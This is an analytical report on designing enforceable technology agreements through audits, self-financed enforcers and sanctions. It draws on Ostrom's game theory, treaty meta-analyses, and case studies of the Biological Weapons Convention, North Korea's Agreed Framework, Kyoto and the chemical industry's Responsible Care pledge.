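# Making Technology Agreements Enforceable: Self-Financing, Audits and Penalties

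## What separates an enforceable agreement from a paper one

A technology agreement is a promise among states or companies to limit or disclose what they do with a technology that can harm other people. Governments have made such agreements about chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and AI companies have made them about testing their models before release. Usually, each party would do better if all of them held back than if none did, but it would do better still if the others held back and it did not.

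An agreement is enforceable when a party that breaks it will probably be caught and will then lose more than it gained. If a violation is unlikely to be detected, or the violator would lose little if caught, the agreement exists only on paper, even if it is worded and signed the same way as an enforceable one.

Signing an agreement is easy because nobody has given anything up yet; the temptation to break it comes later. The American political economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how villagers and fishers manage shared resources, described this problem in *An institutional approach to CPR self-governance*, the second chapter of her book *Governing the Commons* (1990). ("CPR" stands for common-pool resource, such as a pasture or a fishery.) A farmer on a shared canal agrees to take water only in turn because that promise persuades the neighbours to make the same one. Then a drought comes, and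 taking water out of turn for one night may save the crop. The farmer now compares C, the return from keeping the rules, with B, the return from breaking them, and B is often larger. Keeping the rules becomes the better choice if a breach brings a loss S big enough to make C greater than B − S. The loss follows only if somebody notices the breach, so if that happens only one time in four, S must be about four times as large.

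In this report, a commitment is a specific thing that a party promises to do or not to do. Verification is any means of establishing whether parties comply, including audits, inspections, declarations and technical monitoring. In an audit, someone other than the party, with access to non-public information, examines whether the party is keeping a commitment. A sanction is any loss a party suffers as a penalty for a breach, such as a fine, a forfeited deposit, expulsion or exclusion from a market. Self-financing means paying for checks and enforcement from the parties' own fees, levies, deposits or fines rather than from donations or yearly grants.

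A clear commitment, an audit, a penalty and steady funding are each close to useless without the others. If the commitment is to "act responsibly", an auditor has nothing to compare the party's conduct with. If there is a clear commitment and a schedule of large fines but no audit, parties are fined on the basis of rumour. An audit without a sanction also does little. In experiments, Soldà and co-authors found that monitoring did not raise cooperation above the baseline unless a credible punishment came with it. All of this costs money every year, including years when nothing goes wrong and the parties start to question the expense.

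### Three questions to ask of any agreement

A reader can tell a lot about whether an agreement is enforceable from its text by asking who checks compliance, who pays the checker, and what happens when the checker finds a violation.

In an invented example, six frontier developers (companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability) agree not to release a new model before testing whether it can help someone carry out a serious cyberattack. Under the first draft of their agreement, each developer runs its own tests and may hire a consultant to review them. If a developer skips the tests, the six "will consult". However sincere its signers, this agreement exists only on paper, because each developer does its own checking, pays any outside reviewer, and faces only a meeting after a bad finding.

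The second draft keeps the same commitment and changes only the answers to the three questions. A joint body sends its own auditors, who may read the test logs and run the model themselves. The six developers each pay $10 million a year to fund this body. Each has also handed over a deposit, which it forfeits if the auditors find a breach and the finding survives an appeal.

An agreement with good answers to two of these questions can still fail because of a bad answer to the third. If the auditors in the second draft are independent and well paid, but their report goes to a committee on which the accused developer holds a veto, the developer can break its promise and keep its deposit even after the auditors report the violation. If instead the deposit is large and forfeiture is automatic, but the developer picks its own auditor each year, the auditor never reports the violation that would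 trigger forfeiture.

### Ostrom's self-financed enforcement game

The second draft resembles an arrangement that Ostrom (1990) analysed with game theory in *Reflections on the Commons*, the opening chapter of the same book. She imagined two herders who share a meadow. Restraint means that each grazes half the number of animals the meadow can feed. If both show restraint, each makes a profit of 10 units. If neither does, each makes 0. If only one does, he loses 1 and the other, who grazes as many animals as he likes, makes 11.

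A herder and his neighbour each choose whether to overgraze or hold back. If the neighbour holds back, the herder gets 11 by overgrazing and 10 by holding back. If the neighbour overgrazes, the herder gets 0 by overgrazing and −1 by holding back. The herder does better by overgrazing either way, and so does his neighbour, so both overgraze and get 0, although each would get 10 if both held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma. An unenforced promise to hold back does not help because it changes none of these payoffs.

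The usual remedy is an outside authority with the power to punish. In *Reflections on the Commons*, Ostrom considers an authority that fines herders 2 units for overgrazing. She works out what happens if it makes no mistakes, and then if it judges correctly only 70 per cent of the time, missing some cheats and fining some honest herders.

| What the herders do | No authority | Penalty of 2, no mistakes | Penalty of 2, correct 70% of the time |
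|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain themselves | 10 each | 10 each | 9.4 each |
| One overgrazes, one restrains himself | 11 and −1 | 9 and −1 | 9.6 and −1.6 |
| Both overgraze | 0 each | −2 each | −1.4 each |

If the authority makes no mistakes, a herder does better by showing restraint, getting 10 rather than 9 if the other herder also does, and −1 rather than −2 if the other overgrazes. At 70 per cent accuracy, overgrazing is again the better choice, by 9.6 to 9.4 and by −1.4 to −1.6. Both herders then overgraze and end up with −1.4 each, which is worse than they would have done with no authority.

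Suppose the authority fines a cheat with probability y and an honest herder with probability x. A herder does better by showing restraint when 10 − 2x is greater than 11 − 2y, which means y must exceed x by more than one half. An authority that is equally accurate with cheats and honest herders must therefore judge correctly more than 75 per cent of the time. Ostrom also pointed out that these versions of the game leave out the cost of running the authority.

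Her alternative, the "self-financed contract-enforcement game", puts that cost in and calls it e. It goes as follows.

1. Before any animals go onto the meadow, the herders negotiate over how to divide the grazing and how to divide the cost of an outside enforcer.
2. The enforcer names its fee. The herders do not set the fee, but they can refuse it, and if several enforcers compete they can pick the cheapest.
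3. The contract binds only if both herders accept it. Each would veto a lopsided offer, so the one feasible deal is equal grazing and equal shares of e.
4. The enforcer then holds them to that contract and to nothing else.

Suppose the fee is 4, so each herder pays 2 and keeps 8. The herders now choose whether to sign the agreement rather than whether to overgraze. Signing earns each of them 8, while refusing returns them to the unregulated meadow, where each earns 0, so both sign. They would sign as long as each herder's share of the fee was below 10, because cooperation is worth 10 to each of them.

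Comparing this result with the table is uneven because Ostrom assumed that the hired enforcer never fails, whereas the public authority in the last column errs three times in ten. With the same error rate, the enforcer would lose much of its advantage. Ostrom's defence is that herders who use a meadow every year know roughly how many animals it can support, see what their neighbours do, and have a reason to report a cheat, so an enforcer working for them should make fewer mistakes than a distant official.

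Ostrom's example was the inshore fishery at Alanya in Turkey, where about 100 fishers draw lots each September for named fishing sites and then move one site along every day. Anyone who takes a good site out of turn meets the fisher whose turn it is, who has every reason to be there early, so checking takes almost no extra effort. The fishers settled the few infractions at the local coffeehouse. The scientific background paper for the 2009 Nobel Prize in economics, which Ostrom shared, drew on her many studies of fish stocks, pastures, woods and groundwater basins, and credited her with showing that user-managed resources often fare better than standard theories predict. This is evidence that such arrangements can work, but it doesn't give a success rate. Ostrom called the self-financed game "no panacea" because the herders may misjudge the meadow, their monitoring may break down, and the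 enforcer may be unable to do what it promised.

Much of this may not carry over to AI. The fishers of Alanya can see for free when a boat is in the wrong place, but a developer cannot see which tests a rival ran inside its own data centre. The six developers in the invented example would have to pay for that information.

### Why each party would rather let the others pay

Paying for the enforcer looks easy when there are only two herders and both must agree. A herder who refuses to pay has no contract, so he loses more than he saves. Larger groups don't have this incentive to pay unless someone builds it into the agreement.

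In the invented agreement, the joint body costs $60 million a year. If one of the six developers stops paying and the other five cover the gap at $12 million each, that developer saves $10 million and still benefits from audits of its rivals. All six can see that they would gain this way. The enforcer is a public good, meaning that those who do not pay for it benefit anyway, so funding it recreates the dilemma it was supposed to solve.

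In *An institutional approach to CPR self-governance*, Ostrom set out two versions of this difficulty. The political scientist Robert Bates argued that creating a new set of rules is itself a collective dilemma, and the philosopher Jon Elster asked why a selfish worker would go to the trouble of ostracising people who refuse to join the union. Punishing is a burden on the punisher, while everyone shares the benefit. A group could reward its punishers, but someone would have to provide the rewards, which raises the same problem again. Ostrom had no general theory of how groups escape this regress, but she knew of cases in which they had, and she set out to explain those.

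One solution is to make every paying member necessary to the agreement. *Enforcing 'Self-Enforcing' International Environmental Agreements* (McEvoy and Stranlund, 2006) models countries that each pay a fee to an independent body, which audits them at random and fines those that cheat. As a hypothetical example, suppose that cutting pollution costs a country 10 and that each country's cut is worth 3 to every country. If enforcement were free, a treaty would need four members, since four cuts bring each member 12 against a cost of 10, while three bring only 9. An enforcement fee of 3 per member raises the cost to 13, so the treaty needs five members, each of which gains 2. If one left, the other four would each get 12 for 13 and abandon the treaty. The country that left would then lose its gain of 2, so no member has a reason to leave.

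McEvoy and Stranlund concluded from this structure that when enforcement costs money, fewer problems are worth a treaty, but the treaties that do form tend to have more members. They admitted that the second, more surprising result depends on countries coordinating on exactly the right number of members, which gets harder as that number grows. They also thought that resentment of countries that never joined might stop a treaty from forming. In the made-up case, each outsider collects 15 and pays nothing, while each member nets 2.

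McEvoy and Stranlund argue that a treaty can do without an enforcer only if the parties can see each other's conduct perfectly and at no cost. Any breach would then be obvious at once and the others would abandon the treaty, so no member would bother to cheat. This is their reply to economists who doubt that an enforcer is needed, such as Scott Barrett, who wrote in 1998 that once a treaty deters countries from staying outside, "compliance can be enforced free of charge". Where conduct is hidden, a party can sign, cheat and still benefit from everyone else's restraint. Most dangerous technology seems closer to this second case, which is the reason to pay for audits.

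### States have no court above them, and companies do

Every version of the game so far assumes an enforcer that can impose its decisions, which is a large assumption between states. A paper published in the early 1990s by the FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, contrasts treaties with private contracts. People and firms can sign contracts that a national court will enforce, but a state that breaks a treaty cannot be made to defend itself before the International Court of Justice. If the Court rules against it, nobody can force it to bear the punishment. Some states accept the Court's jurisdiction in advance, but nobody can force them to bear a punishment either. Two governments may therefore hire an enforcer, as Ostrom's herders did, and then find that it can issue a fine but not collect it.

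A treaty therefore has to be self-enforcing, which means that each state must find it worthwhile to stay in, given what the others will do if it leaves. This can severely limit what a treaty achieves. In the FAO paper's worked example, ten identical countries earn 38,000 units between them if none cooperates and 200,000 if all do. The largest self-enforcing treaty has three members and raises the total to only 57,200, because a fourth country would get 5,600 by joining and 6,200 by staying out. Other assumptions about costs and benefits give anything from no members to all ten. But *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) concludes from two different models that such treaties can achieve little when many countries share the resource.

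States have substitutes for a court, chiefly the power to refuse trade. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) argued that a climate treaty must enforce both participation and compliance. He thought trade restrictions might do both, but warned that restrictions strong enough to matter may not be credible. Ostrom's cases are of limited help here because the villagers and fishers she studied mostly lived under a government that could back their rules. In *Suspicious Collaborators*, Hanlon, Olivier and Schlager (2019) noted that, with a couple of notable exceptions, scholars had not examined how monitoring and enforcement work when governments are the main parties.

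Companies start from a better position. If the six developers in the invented example sign a contract with a forfeitable deposit and one refuses to give up its deposit, the others can sue. They can also name a private arbitrator, which Ostrom described as common among businesses that want to keep enforcement costs down. But this requires a contract, and voluntary pledges, including the White House Accord of 2026, usually give nobody a claim to bring to court. The contract also has to be legal. The FAO paper noted that many countries forbid cartel agreements between firms, and a promise among competitors to delay their products can look very much like one, so the developers would need to settle that question with competition authorities before signing.

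The advantage shrinks again when the companies sit in different countries. A court can seize a deposit held in its jurisdiction. If the money and the data centres are abroad, collecting depends on another government, which may refuse if it regards its developer as a national asset.

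## Diagnose treaties that were signed and then broken

States have signed more than 250,000 treaties, and nobody has measured whether nearly all of them changed anything. The widest attempt to find out is *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022), a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many separate studies. Steven Hoffman described the search in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. His team searched 24,096 records from 11 databases and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects numerically. Only 82 of them gave enough detail to pool. The analysis covered 53 treaties.

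Because the studies measured outcomes as different as child labour and migration, the team converted each result to a common scale, the Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its uncertainty. A Z of 0 means the study found no effect, and a Z above about 2 means chance alone would rarely produce so strong a result. The team then pooled these figures within six fields and tested whether treaties with certain design features did better than those without them.

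Only trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. For the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime affairs and security, the pooled studies showed no significant effect in the intended direction. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results, including an association with more child labour. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments sign such treaties for diplomatic credit, knowing that little will happen if they ignore them.

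The team looked at four design features. Transparency mechanisms make parties share information, oversight mechanisms monitor them, and complaint mechanisms let someone bring a grievance. Enforcement mechanisms, as co-author Mathieu Poirier explained in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, let a court, committee or other legal authority impose a specific consequence. Outside trade and finance, only enforcement was associated with better results. Experiments by Soldà and co-authors also suggested that enforcement helps.

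The finding rests on very few treaties, though. According to Down To Earth's *More harm than good*, nine of the 20 trade and finance treaties had an enforcement mechanism, as did two of the five environmental ones and none of the other 28. So outside trade and finance, the case for enforcement compares two environmental treaties that had a mechanism with 31 treaties of various kinds that didn't. If those two did well for some other reason, such as the pollutant being cheap to replace, their success would look like an effect of enforcement.

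Nobody assigned the treaties' designs at random. A government that already means to comply loses nothing by accepting a sanction, so treaties with sanctions may attract the most willing members. But governments with bad records can also sign treaties to look better. Down To Earth mentions two studies of the Convention against Torture, one finding that signatories became less likely to torture and the other that they became more likely to. The Z-statistic also mixes the size of an effect with the amount of data behind it, so a tiny effect measured in a hundred countries can score higher than a large one measured in ten.

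Two other results complicate the lesson. Trade treaties worked whether or not they had an enforcement mechanism, perhaps because a country that raises its tariffs can expect its trading partners to raise theirs, even if the treaty doesn't provide for it. The measured effects of treaties were also largest around signing, much smaller at ratification and absent once a treaty came into force. Hoffman takes this as a sign that treaties work through the attention and social pressure surrounding the negotiations. If he is right, a penalty imposed ten years later matters less than the enforcement result suggests.

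Under most human rights treaties, oversight means a committee of experts reading reports that governments have written about themselves. Its poor record is therefore weak evidence about inspectors who can enter a plant and take samples. Individual cases are more useful than averages for judging that kind of inspection.

### The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972, took effect in 1975 and was the first treaty to outlaw an entire category of weapon. Its parties promise never to develop, make or keep biological weapons and to destroy any they have. If one party suspects another of breaking the treaty, it can ask for consultations or take the matter to the UN Security Council. The Soviet Union, as a permanent member of the Council, could veto any investigation of itself.

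The Soviet Union was one of the three depositary governments of the Biological Weapons Convention. In 1973 and 1974, after signing, it set up Biopreparat, an organisation presented as a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise. Biopreparat employed tens of thousands of people, and its scientists secretly worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons, alongside laboratories that the army ran directly.

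An accident nearly exposed the programme in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The United States asked for an explanation. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and because the convention gave nobody the right to visit the site, the cause remained in dispute for more than a decade. Biopreparat was finally exposed by Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of one of its institutes, who defected to Britain in 1989 and described the whole system. In 1992, 17 years after the treaty took force, President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed and ordered it to stop.

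The closest test of whether inspectors would have found the Soviet weapons programme sooner came in January 1991, when British and American experts toured several Biopreparat sites by invitation. Their hosts had cleaned up beforehand and kept them out of some rooms, but the visitors still left convinced that they had seen a weapons programme. However, they had Pasechnik's account to guide them. An inspector without it would have had a harder job, because the same fermenter can grow a vaccine strain or a weapon.

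That difficulty helped defeat the one serious attempt at a remedy. From 1995, governments negotiated in Geneva over a protocol that would have added compulsory declarations, visits to laboratories and a permanent inspectorate. The United States rejected a compromise text in the summer of 2001. American officials argued that inspections would miss a determined cheat while exposing the secrets of drug companies and American biodefence laboratories. The other governments did not go on without the United States.

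The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) today has a small secretariat, the Implementation Support Unit, which the parties fund. In a 2025 background paper for a UN conference on the Middle East, the unit reported a staff of four, up from three before 2022, for a treaty with 189 parties. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the convention's annual budget at $1.4 million, when the unit still had three staff; the inspectorate for chemical weapons spends roughly €80 million a year. The unit organises meetings and collects the parties' annual reports on their laboratories, vaccine plants and disease outbreaks. The most reports it has counted in a single year is 113, so about 40 per cent of the parties sent nothing even that year. Nobody audits the reports, and the Soviet Union, which filed them from 1987, left out its weapons programme.

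Governments reopened the question of verification in 2022, when they set up a working group to strengthen the convention. The group adopts its report by consensus, so any one government can block it. In December 2025, according to CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025), the annual meeting of the parties opened and closed on the same day because Russia objected to the procedure, as it had in the two previous years. By August 2026, governments had provisionally agreed on most of the working group's text, as CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) recorded, but only five working days remained before the group's mandate expired. Even if the group succeeded in December, inspections would have to be negotiated later, because the compliance paragraphs under discussion in August set out only what future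 talks on verification might cover.

The convention still has defenders. CBW Events acknowledges that it lacks institutions and formal verification, and points out that biological weapons have not spread in the way many people feared. The treaty may have helped by making such weapons shameful to own, but another reason is probably that generals never much wanted them. The United States gave up its programme in 1969, before the treaty existed.

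### Inspectors caught North Korea, but the deal that followed ran short of money

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear sites. North Korea delayed inspections until 1992, then declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors took samples at the Yongbyon nuclear complex, and the mix of isotopes pointed to several operations over three years. In February 1993 the agency asked to examine two more sites, where it suspected that North Korea had hidden the waste. North Korea refused, and a month later it gave the three months' notice the treaty requires for withdrawal, but it suspended the notice one day before the period ended.

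Within months, a few inspectors taking samples had found the kind of evidence that the biological convention never produced about the Soviet Union. But the IAEA could only report the breach to the Security Council, where China opposed sanctions. The Council merely urged North Korea to reconsider, and the United States ended up negotiating on its own.

The result was the Agreed Framework of 21 October 1994. North Korea would freeze its existing nuclear plants and eventually dismantle them. In return, according to the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO), the United States would finance and build two light-water reactors, which are less convenient for making bomb material, and supply 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year until the first reactor was ready. The United States, South Korea and Japan created KEDO in March 1995 to deliver the reactors and oil. Inspectors would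 monitor the frozen plants, but they would have to wait until much of the reactor work was finished for the full accounting of old plutonium that North Korea had refused in 1993.

KEDO had large bills and no dependable income. It relied mainly on voluntary contributions from its members, according to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1999). (GAO, then the General Accounting Office, audits federal spending for the US Congress.) An earlier GAO report (1997) put the estimated cost of the reactors at $4 billion, most of which South Korea and Japan expected to pay. By April 1997 those two countries had contributed about $38 million, and half of that was collateral for loans KEDO was already using to buy the oil it had to supply each year.

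A year later the fuel oil shipments were close to stopping. Financial Times' *Fuel oil supplier seeks N Korea cash* (1998) reported debts of $47 million and a warning from KEDO's American director that without new money the shipments would end "in the not too distant future". In the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 105-652*, the opening speaker asked how KEDO had fallen into debt and behind on its oil deliveries, and why North Korea was accusing the United States of breaking its core commitments. Congress voted on the American contribution each year, and some members disliked the whole agreement. They threatened to withhold the money for 1999 before Congress granted the full $35 million, according to Arms Control Association's *Congress Okays KEDO Funding; Japan Lifts LWR Funding Block*.

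The American grant was too small anyway. GAO found that North Korea had received 1.9 million tons of oil by July 1999 at a cost of about $222 million, or about $117 a ton. At that price a year's supply cost about $58 million, and the grant covered three-fifths of it. The reactor funding also had a gap, which Nuclear Engineering International traced to how the members split the cost in 1998. South Korea took 70 per cent. Japan took 30 per cent for two years and 22 per cent after that, which left 8 per cent for other countries to cover voluntarily.

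In October 2002 American officials confronted North Korea with evidence that it was secretly trying to enrich uranium, a second route to a bomb. KEDO's board then stopped the oil deliveries, and North Korea expelled the inspectors and announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It claimed that it owed only one more day's notice because it had served the rest in 1993. KEDO's members gave up on the reactors in May 2006, as Asia Business Daily's *North Korea Nuclear Development Halts "Inter-Korean Light Water Reactor" Project* records. That October North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon.

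People still disagree about who caused the Framework to collapse. The United States argues that North Korea cheated first and on purpose. The Framework dealt mainly with reactors and plutonium, but it obliged North Korea to carry out an earlier agreement with the South that ruled out enrichment. North Korea replied that the oil had come late, the reactors were years behind their 2003 target date, and Washington had never normalised relations as promised. Critics of the Bush administration add that it abandoned a working freeze on plutonium over an enrichment effort whose progress it could not establish. In 2007 an American intelligence official told senators that the agencies were highly confident North Korea had sought enrichment equipment but only moderately confident that the effort had continued. Three years later North Korea showed a visiting American scientist a hall full of centrifuges.

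The enrichment charge looks sound, and enrichment was the graver breach. Nobody can establish whether delivering the oil and reactors on time would have prevented it. North Korea seems to have begun buying the technology in the late 1990s, which could mean that it had stopped believing in the bargain or that it had never meant to keep it. Because the funding was erratic, North Korea could point to real American lapses when the accusations began, and an honest partner would have had the same complaint.

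### Canada left Kyoto before its penalty fell due

Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, industrial countries accepted limits on their greenhouse gas emissions for 2008 to 2012. On paper, the protocol had nearly everything the other two agreements lacked. Its targets were numerical, countries reported their emissions every year, and teams of outside experts reviewed the figures. Its compliance committee had an enforcement branch with a fixed schedule of consequences. A country that exceeded its target had to make up the excess in the next period with 30 per cent added, so an excess of 100 million tons would become a debt of 130 million. The country also lost the right to sell emission permits.

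Under the Kyoto Protocol, Canada had promised to bring its emissions 6 per cent below their 1990 level. By 2009 they were about 17 per cent above it. In December 2011 the environment minister, Peter Kent, announced that Canada would withdraw, saying that staying in would mean spending 14 billion Canadian dollars on other countries' permits. The protocol let any party leave on a year's notice. Canada's withdrawal took effect on 15 December 2012, about two weeks before the target period ended and well before anyone could have declared it in breach.

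The penalty was weak even for a country that stayed in the treaty. It was a deduction from the country's next target, which the country itself negotiated. A country that expected a deduction could hold out for a looser target or refuse to accept one at all, as Japan and Russia did for the second period. The penalty also wasn't legally binding, because the parties never adopted the amendment needed to make it so. Barrett argues that a climate treaty has to enforce participation as well as compliance, and this one didn't enforce participation. The invented agreement among six AI developers would have the same weakness if a developer could resign and take back its deposit in the week before the auditors reported.

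Kyoto still reduced emissions, according to *Did the Kyoto Protocol fail?* (2016), which compared countries that had taken on commitments with similar countries that had not and found a measurable drop in carbon dioxide emissions from the commitments. Its statistical methods partly correct for the possibility that countries already heading toward lower emissions were the most willing to sign. The enforcement branch could also be effective in smaller matters. In 2008 it suspended Greece from trading permits because the country's system for counting emissions did not meet the rules. Greece fixed the system and was trading again within the year. It wanted to stay in the market, so the threat of exclusion had some force. Canada, by contrast, would have been buying permits, so it had nothing to lose from a ban on selling them.

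### Why states keep treaties, and why they break them

The law scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in *On Compliance* (1993) that deliberate cheating of the Soviet kind is rare. States spend years negotiating a treaty and need not sign it, so the text usually suits them. Officials then follow it by default, because they have routines to run and don't want to reargue every decision. The Chayeses gave three main reasons why states fall short: the wording is ambiguous and parties read it differently in good faith; a government lacks the money, staff or control over its own industry to do what it promised; or the change takes time. They thought punishment would fix none of these, and recommended managing the problem through clearer rules, open reporting, a forum for disputes and help for states that need it. *International Environmental Treaty Enforcement* (2006) quotes their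 verdict that writing deterrent sanctions into treaties is "largely a waste of time".

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996). They accepted that compliance is high but asked what the treaties required. They measured a treaty's depth by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. A treaty that obliges a country to do what it had planned anyway will have a perfect record and no effect. Ostrom's canal example shows why depth matters. A shallow treaty leaves little to gain by cheating, so almost any sanction is enough to deter it. As the treaty demands more, the gain from cheating grows, and the sanction has to grow with it. The good record of treaties without sanctions would then show only that states avoid signing deep treaties unless they can enforce them.

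Compliance rates cannot decide between the two views, because both predict high ones. The test is what each party would have done without a treaty, and Kyoto comes close to showing that. In a 2016 review, Igor Shishlov and colleagues found that all 36 countries that took part to the end met their targets, nine of them by using the protocol's market mechanisms. This record is weaker support for the managerial view than it appears, because Russia and Ukraine met their targets without doing anything, their emissions having collapsed with the Soviet economy before the protocol existed. Canada, which faced one of the deeper commitments, left. Downs and his co-authors would expect this pattern.

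The biological convention also fits their account. The United States gave up almost nothing by signing, because President Nixon had already closed the American programme, while the Soviet Union would have had to give up a huge secret enterprise. The line between defensive and offensive research is blurred, and governments do argue about it in good faith, but that ambiguity can't explain why the Soviet Union built a false civilian front. The Soviet state also had the capacity to comply, since it only had to stop the work.

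The Chayeses' account better explains the late oil deliveries. KEDO fell behind because its members had not given it enough money, and a fine would only have added to its debt. Their account also fits Greece's faulty emissions count, although the remedy there included a suspension. Small ministries with nobody to fill in the forms probably account for many of the missing reports under the biological convention. North Korea's enrichment, however, was concealed and deliberate, so the two sides of the Agreed Framework breached it in different ways.

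Hoffman and colleagues' results somewhat support Downs, since enforcement was associated with success and transparency was not. Their finding that effects peak at signing is some evidence against Downs. Neither result is strong evidence, because the data include only two enforced treaties outside trade.

A party short of money and a party that is cheating may both miss the same deadline. Concealment is the best available clue to cheating. KEDO's director told a newspaper about the debts, and the Greek flaws turned up in an open review, whereas the Soviet Union invented a story about meat. An agreement can therefore offer help and extra time to a party that reports its own shortfall, and reserve the heavy sanction for a breach that a party hid. This only works with inspections, because a party that expects none has no reason to admit a failure.

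## Diagnose industry pledges that were not kept

The best-studied industry pledge is Responsible Care, a programme that American chemical companies adopted in 1989. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30 to 14 per cent. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) cites industry polls in which people who did not live near a plant did not distinguish between chemical companies. An accident at one company could therefore hurt even careful competitors, so the industry's trade association made the programme a condition of membership.

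Members accepted ten guiding principles and six codes, which listed more than 100 management practices but did not say what results companies should achieve. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but gave no amount, so a company could satisfy it by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association's policy was to expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but a member of its board described the approach as "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member when King and Lenox wrote.

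### Members of Responsible Care did no better than outsiders

King and Lenox asked whether informal pressure could replace sanctions. Some scholars thought it could, because executives would shame laggards at private meetings and companies would copy each other's better methods. Others expected companies to join to improve their reputations and then do little.

The test used the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal register in which American factories must report their emissions of listed chemicals. King and Lenox had figures for 1987 to 1996 from 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies, of which 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They weighted emissions of each chemical by its toxicity. They estimated what a plant of a given size, in a given branch of the industry, would normally emit in a given year, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that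 estimate.

In 1990 the members were dirtier than other companies in the same branches. Over the next six years they also improved more slowly than non-members, relative to their branches. But when King and Lenox adjusted for fixed differences between companies, the effect of membership was no longer statistically significant. That method estimates the effect only from the few companies that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox therefore hesitated to claim that the programme had done harm, but were more confident that it had not helped.

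Over the same years, the whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half. Anyone who looked only at this total would have thought the pledge was working.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, re-examined the question using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. Their main worry was that companies choose whether to join. The programme will look worse than it is if companies join because they expect trouble cutting pollution and want help, and better than it is if they join to get credit for cuts they would have made anyway. In an earlier draft, they noted that the air pollution intensity of members' plants had fallen by 11.8 per cent a year in the 1990s, against 2.6 per cent for other plants. That gap alone doesn't show that the programme worked, because members' plants had started out dirtier, and a dirty plant usually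 has more cheap improvements left to make.

To separate the programme's effect from the decision to join, the study used pressures that push a company to join but don't directly affect the plant in question. For example, if local officials press Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care then costs Dow little extra. Dow joins, and its Louisiana plant becomes a member's plant although nothing has changed there. Comparing many such plants with similar ones owned by non-members gives a less biased estimate of the programme's effect. The method assumes that plants with the same owner do not share technology. The estimate will overstate the programme's benefit if cleaner methods spread from New Jersey to Louisiana, and understate it if the two plants share dirty methods.

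By the published estimate, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent relative to an equivalent plant owned by a non-member. The average plant in the sample was cutting its pollution by about 4 per cent a year, so the increase offset roughly four years of reductions.

A promise to pollute less could lead to more pollution if membership works as a smoke screen, as King and Lenox had suggested. A company that can point to the codes after an accident, or when campaigners complain, is under less pressure than before and may make less effort. Neither study observed managers reasoning this way, so the explanation remains a conjecture, but it fits the finding that dirtier companies were more likely to join.

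### Outside certification came later and changed little

In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative replied that a modernised management system had replaced Responsible Care's old codes and that a new security programme included third-party verification. He also pointed out that the Johannesburg world summit had just recognised Responsible Care as a leading initiative.

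The association had already tried a milder check, starting in 1996, in which people from other chemical companies reviewed each member's procedures. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) describes how a campaign group, the Public Interest Research Group, tested the programme's openness before and after that change. In 1992 the group telephoned 192 members' facilities with nine questions about policies that the programme required them to make public, and only about 19 answered all nine. When it repeated the exercise in 1998, a quarter of the facilities were willing and able to give the required information.

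From 2005 the association required every member to obtain certification from an independent third party and to renew it every three years, which was close to what critics had asked for. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) used data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 to compare members with non-members before and after the change, and found no statistically discernible effect on emissions. An earlier draft had suggested a reduction, and some papers still cite it. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made a similar comparison across 1,136 facilities and found no significant effect on accidents.

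Accidents are the only measure on which the programme may have done some good. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran found that members had fewer accidents than non-members between 1988 and 2001. In their 2014 draft, Li and colleagues did not find this advantage in data from 1995 onwards, perhaps because the other companies had caught up. Companies also have a reason to prevent accidents even without certification, because an explosion costs the plant's owner a great deal, and much more than emissions that drift off the site.

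A likely reason for certification's weak results is that certifiers checked only whether a company had the required management practices. The programme still set no emissions level for them to check, so a plant could have all of these practices and emit as much as before.

King and Lenox contrasted Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American nuclear plant operators run. One scholar credits the institute with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. It covered few companies, which competed less fiercely than chemical firms did, and it had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The institute twice gave the commission its own assessment of a plant, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. The chemical association had no such regulator to call on, and antitrust law limited the penalties it could impose on its own.

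The two industries also differed in what they were protecting. The fishers of Alanya ruin their own livelihood if they overfish. A chemical company loses little directly from polluting a river, but the industry's bad reputation does hurt it. King and Lenox observed that a trade association can repair that reputation by influencing public opinion instead of reducing pollution.

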